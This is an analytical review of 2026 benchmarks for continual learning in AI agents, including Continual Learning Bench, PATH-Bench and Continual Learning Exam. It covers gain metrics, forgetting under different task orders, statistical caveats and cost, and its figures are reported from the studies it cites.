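*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the same agent twice on each problem, once with its accumulated experience and once after a reset, and subtracting the second score from the first. The model's general ability and the problem's difficulty affect both scores, so the difference mostly reflects the accumulated experience. The reset agent needs no separate training, unlike the single-task expert that the DARPA evaluators used for comparison.

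An agent with memories also reads more text and often computes for longer, so a positive difference doesn't establish that its memory is well organized. The paper therefore adds comparisons with an agent that reads its full history, one that retrieves from a fixed store, and one that uses the same amount of computation. The evaluator must also decide what a reset removes, because clearing a database of memories leaves behind any files or settings the agent changed while working.

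Memory can help an agent early in its lifetime and hurt it later. One experiment in the paper tested Mem0, a system that extracts memories from conversations, on the same 50 questions after different amounts of training. Mem0 scored 7.1 points higher than a reset copy after 64 dialogues, but 10.4 points lower after 128 and 13.9 points lower after 256. The two scores weren't exactly equal even before training, because Mem0 kept storing memories during the test.

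### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six streams of problems around this comparison.

| Domain | Stream | What an agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of a frequency band | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are |
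| Epidemiology | 20 datasets on a fictional disease | What determines survival across studies |
| Database questions | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean |
| Poker | 120 hands against three kinds of opponent | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture shop | Growth rates and the effect of prices |

A domain had to meet three criteria. Agents had to start well below the highest possible score, and general training could not supply what they lacked. The problems had to share a hidden structure that nobody described to the agent. The agent also had to get usable feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, so that earlier problems helped with later ones. These criteria rule out stringing together problems from ordinary benchmarks, because benchmark designers try to make problems independent. Two or three specialists also reviewed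 each domain to check that it was realistic and that a system with memory should improve.

The epidemiology stream only loosely meets the third criterion, because agents receive no score between datasets and can learn only by checking whether the studies agree with one another. Agents also learned the least in this domain.

In the database stream, an agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables have uninformative names such as "g2_reviews", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. The reward for a correct answer is 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries the agent used, so a correct answer after three queries gets 0.8. A wrong answer gets 0.

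After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old column remains, so an agent that relies on its old notes gets an outdated price and no error message. Other changes split the dates of some reviews into separate year and month columns and delete 30 percent of the original dates. The agent has to discard some of its notes and keep the rest.

### Gain, and a worked example

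Asawa and colleagues call the benefit of experience gain:

gain = reward with accumulated experience − reward of the same system without it

To compare domains, they divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

For example, the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 out of 40 on the database questions with experience and 8.20 without, a gain of 13.85. The largest possible gain was 31.80, so the normalised gain was 13.85/31.80, or 43.6 percent.

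Normalised reward uses the same formula, but replaces the system's own memoryless score with the score of one fixed model, GPT-5.4. A system with a stronger model can therefore get a higher normalised reward without learning more.

The table gives averages over the six domains, in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals for gain. Cost is for one run through all six domains. "Full context" means the agent keeps its whole history, and "notepad" means it maintains its own notes. ACE is a system that keeps a playbook of lessons.

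| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
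| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.6 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for reward and for most comparisons of gain. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full context have practically the same gain, and Mem0 has the lower reward because its memoryless copy did worse. All these models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, so they are from an earlier generation than the agents in some of the later tests below.

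### What the average gain hides

Nearly half of the gain of the leading system, full-context Sonnet 4.6, comes from sales forecasting. Based on the published totals, its normalised gain is 71 percent on sales forecasting, 25 on database questions, 24 on radio monitoring, 23 on software repair, 7 on epidemiology and 3 on poker. In sales forecasting, each year's data covers one shop and older files disappear, so an agent with memory has more data to fit. That advantage is realistic, but it differs from working out an opponent's strategy in poker. Without sales forecasting, the average gain falls from 25.4 to 16.3 percent.

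Experience can also hurt performance. Five of the 12 systems won fewer chips at poker with experience than without it. In sales forecasting, one agent concluded from a single year's feedback that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and predicted no growth for five years. After the next score, it concluded it had underestimated sales, and predicted growth of about 16 percent a year.

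There is good reason to report both gain and reward, because a large gain may only mean that the memoryless copy was very bad. On epidemiology, the notepad agent with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain of all 12 systems but the lowest reward. Its predictions were worse than a flat average for every group of patients, and without its notes they were even worse.

The confidence intervals for gain are probably too narrow. Asawa and colleagues ran each system with experience five times but its memoryless copy only once, and they calculated the standard errors as if that single result were exact. If the copy's score varied as much between runs as the system's own, the true standard error of the gain would be about 2.4 times as large. Claude Code's gain at poker, 58.5 big blinds with a standard error of 29.4, could then easily be due to chance.

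They also split gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem of each new stage, when the agent can use only what it learned in earlier stages, and plasticity is the gain on all other problems. In the database stream, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability, and the agent has no experience yet at question 1. They weight each part by its number of problems, so a small stability figure doesn't by itself indicate forgetting.

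### PATH-Bench: choosing the history

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of task order. In a small initial experiment, four agents went through the same 50 tasks from an earlier benchmark, *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), in two different orders, three times each. Clin, an agent that stores causal rules, had the best average performance in one order and the worst in the other. The other three agents kept their relative positions. Yang and colleagues give only the ranks, so a small difference in scores could have produced Clin's change in rank.

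To build histories deliberately, they needed to know which tasks help with which. They took 120 programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 120 tool-use tasks from WildToolBench, and measured how much a model with fixed weights benefited from seeing one task as a worked example before attempting another:

M(i,j) = score on task j after seeing task i − score on task j with no example

For each of three models, the average of this value over five runs gave one vote. A positive average counted as helpful, a negative one as harmful and exactly zero as neutral, and two matching votes decided the label. The method takes less computation than running an agent's whole learning process for each pair, but 120 tasks form 14,280 ordered pairs, so three models and five runs still required 214,200 attempts per benchmark.

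Single votes are unreliable. The published agreement rates imply that all three models agreed on only about 25 percent of the programming pairs and 19 percent of the tool-use pairs, compared with the 11 percent expected from random votes among three equally likely answers. The relations are more dependable when several are used together. When Yang and colleagues gave one of the models three to 12 helpful programming tasks as examples, its score rose by 9 to 14 points. The same number of harmful tasks lowered it by 10 to 16 points.

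Each test sequence follows one task, the probe:

1. The agent attempts the probe with no experience.
2. It works through five tasks that should help with the probe.
3. It attempts the probe again, which sets the reference score.
4. It works through 100 more tasks and attempts the probe again after every 6 to 12 of them.

In a helpful history, 70 of the 100 tasks should help with the probe, and in an interfering history, 70 should hurt performance on it. The agent is not allowed to store anything from its attempts at the probe. Yang and colleagues made 50 sequences of each kind for each benchmark and ran each one five times with eight agents, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

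### Forgetting under helpful and interfering histories

Forgetting here is the average amount by which later probe scores fall below the reference, counting rises as zero. Backward transfer is the average rise above the reference, counting shortfalls as zero. Net change is backward transfer minus forgetting. The table gives results on the programming tasks, in percentage points, for HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves records of past work, and AutoSkill, which turns them into reusable skills.

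| Agent | History | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG-v2 | Helpful | 5.32 | 10.31 | +4.99 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Interfering | 16.15 | 5.99 | −10.16 |
| AutoSkill | Helpful | 7.04 | 6.91 | −0.13 |
| AutoSkill | Interfering | 7.90 | 7.43 | −0.47 |

HippoRAG-v2's forgetting tripled under interfering histories, while AutoSkill's hardly changed. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to AutoSkill filtering its experience before using it, which HippoRAG-v2 does not do.

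Noise alone can produce scores as high as AutoSkill's. Suppose an agent solves the probe 70 percent of the time whatever its history, and the evaluator averages five runs at each point. Because the formula ignores rises, the agent would show about 11 points of forgetting and 11 points of backward transfer. The net change would average zero, so it is the safer measure. Testing a copy of each agent without memory would show how much of the measured forgetting comes from noise, but Yang and colleagues report only average performance for the model without memory.

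According to the published formulas, the five warm-up tasks also raised HippoRAG-v2's probe score by about 17 points in the interfering sequences and lowered it slightly in the helpful ones. The score therefore had further to fall in the interfering sequences, and after falling it was still 7 points above the first attempt. The two kinds of sequence probably used different probes, since a task needs many harmful relations to anchor an interfering sequence and many helpful ones to anchor a helpful sequence.

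A further experiment avoids this problem by using the same probe throughout. The agent attempts it three times, working through five tasks after the first attempt and five more after the second. Each group of five is entirely helpful or entirely harmful, which gives four combinations. Helpful tasks raised the next probe score of all eight agents. Harmful tasks lowered it for only four, by as much as 14.7 points, and the other four still improved. When harmful tasks came first and helpful ones second, seven of the eight agents recovered. In the reverse order, five lost part of what they had gained. The most recent tasks therefore had the most effect, which is stronger evidence that order matters than the larger experiment provides.

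The effect was small on the tool-use tasks. Probe scores stayed within about five points of the reference, and three agents mostly scored no worse with interfering histories than with helpful ones.

Yang and colleagues also tried a filter that keeps, summarizes or discards each retrieved memory before the agent uses it. The filter reduced forgetting in every condition for the three agents they tested, but AutoSkill's average performance on programming fell by 2 to 3 points.

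### Averaging over orders or comparing them

Asawa and colleagues try to remove the effect of order by reshuffling the problems for each of their five runs and averaging the results. They mostly reshuffle problems within stages, so the database always changes after question 20, and the poker opponent who never folds always comes first. Their results therefore apply to one sequence of stages. They also run each order only once, so readers can't separate variation caused by order from variation caused by chance.

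Yang and colleagues choose sequences they expect to be good or bad for the probe, much as EDGE does for image classes. This helps a designer learn what could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often real work would arrive in such an order.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Subtracting the memoryless model's average performance from HippoRAG-v2's, as in the gain measure, gives an advantage on the programming tasks of 0.3 points under helpful histories and 0.2 under interfering ones. By that measure, the kind of history made almost no difference, although forgetting on the probe tripled. Yang and colleagues picked the harmful tasks for their effect on the probe, and those tasks need not harm one another. The probe result is more relevant to a user who depends on one recurring job, and the average is more relevant to a user with varied work.

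### Benchmarks with a planned order

*LifelongAgentBench* has operating-system, database and knowledge-graph environments, and links its tasks through named skills. In the operating-system environment, these skills are ordinary commands such as "grep" and "chmod". Yang and colleagues' first experiment shows that the tasks can run in more than one order. Asawa and colleagues object that skills of this kind are general capabilities. A current model probably knows what "chmod" does before the test begins, so it may have little left to learn.

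*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts 100 tasks in each of five domains, such as law and finance, into one order from easy to hard. A language model judged which tasks should help with which others, and a program used those judgments to order them. The agent gets feedback after each task and may write or revise skills.

In 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain, agents scored higher on average when they worked through the tasks in sequence than when they solved each task in isolation. This comparison counted only tasks with valid answers in both settings. In a smaller comparison of two models and three domains, agents averaged 0.469 on isolated tasks, 0.582 when they maintained a skill library, and 0.585 when they kept only their context and feedback. The skill library therefore added nothing on average, which agrees with Asawa and colleagues' finding about full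 context.

Some of the improvement may come from learning how answers are graded. On healthcare questions that require an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 when it took each question alone and 0.857 when it took them in sequence, with or without a skill library. An agent could improve that much by learning the expected format, without learning any medicine.

Written lessons can also fit the early tasks too closely. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested three programs that rewrite an agent's instructions or code, including their own company's product. One of the three, GEPA, expanded a prompt from 5 lines to 103, with details that seemed to come from the first tasks. After new tasks were added to the test, the agent with this prompt passed 54.5 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the original agent. Those percentages are consistent with 22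 tasks tried twice each. The difference would then be a single attempt, so the prompt is better evidence of the problem than the score.

Of these tests, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) fixes the order of work most strictly. It has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. Every system works through the tasks in the same order and keeps its memory between them. In one task, the agent first lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, and later writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2 percent of the levels with one submission per level, and 47.7 percent when it could revise failed work after feedback.

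Neither number measures learning across tasks. Levels that an agent never reaches count as failures, so a system that learned nothing but had a constant 75 percent chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46 percent of the levels. The median improvement of 5.3 points between the two settings reflects both the feedback and the second try. The paper acknowledges that measuring what agents carry from one task to the next would require a separate comparison, with memory reset before each task.

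Grading adds more uncertainty. A submission passes only if it meets every item on its level's checklist, about 27 in all. The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.9 percent of items. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one item on more than half of the levels, although many of those submissions would fail anyway.

In *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries to solve seven mystery stories in sequence by asking up to 20 questions about each, with fewer hints each time and none for the last. The evaluators use seven orders so that each story comes last once, and they compare the agent's score on the last story with its score on the same story without the earlier six. Of five models, only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly improved, by 12.6 points out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest final score but gained only 2.8 points, so ranking the models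 by final score would not have shown which one benefited most from experience. This design controls for the difficulty of the last story, but each final score requires a full seven-story run.

### Pretraining, cost and orders chosen by a model

Guan and colleagues took their tasks from public benchmarks, including mathematics competitions and GAIA, a test of general assistants. The models may have trained on some of the questions and answers. Subtracting the score of an agent that works alone corrects for what the model could already do, but answers it already knew would still leave less room for improvement. Feedback on earlier tasks might also help a model recognize a familiar benchmark and reproduce its answers, which would look like learning.

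Most of Asawa and colleagues' domains use renamed columns, a fictional disease or an invented shop to limit the use of prior knowledge. Software repair is the exception, because its bugs come from two public projects. GPT-5.4 with full context gained only 0.69 points out of 19 on software repair, with a standard error of 1.96. Prior knowledge of the code could be one reason for the small gain. The bugs may also have had little in common.

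An agent that keeps its full history in context becomes expensive over a long stream of problems. It rereads that history with every new problem, so the total amount of text it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of problems. Going from 40 problems to 400 multiplies the total by almost 100, if all the problems are the same length and the history still fits in the context. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, but the cost still grows in the same way. Full context did well in streams of 12 to 120 problems, but a memory system that loses to it there could still be the better choice for a year of work.

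Gains from extra computation can also be mistaken for learning. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the second submission raised Opus 5's completion by 5.5 points and its cost by 75 percent, from $411 to $721. Claude Sonnet 5 improved more, from 27.0 to 40.2 percent, but its cost more than doubled, from $221 to $506. Isolating the effect of feedback would require a third setting that allows a second try but gives no feedback.

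When a language model chooses the order of tasks, the test also depends on how that model groups them. Two people audited 400 of the judgements behind Guan and colleagues' sequences and agreed with 89 percent of them. This shows that the judgements are plausible, but not that agents benefit from the order. In the robot tasks of Continual World, similar descriptions were a poor guide to transfer. The planned order may also be closer to random than it seems. On one measure, the five preceding tasks covered 25.7 percent of the skills a task needed, compared with 20.4 percent after random shuffling. Guan and colleagues did not run the agents in a shuffled order, so the agents' gains may owe little to the planning.

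Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each example, which is better evidence than an opinion. But one of their three voting models was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which all eight agents also used. A history that interferes with that model may be harmless to another, so an evaluator who changes the model would have to measure the pairs again.
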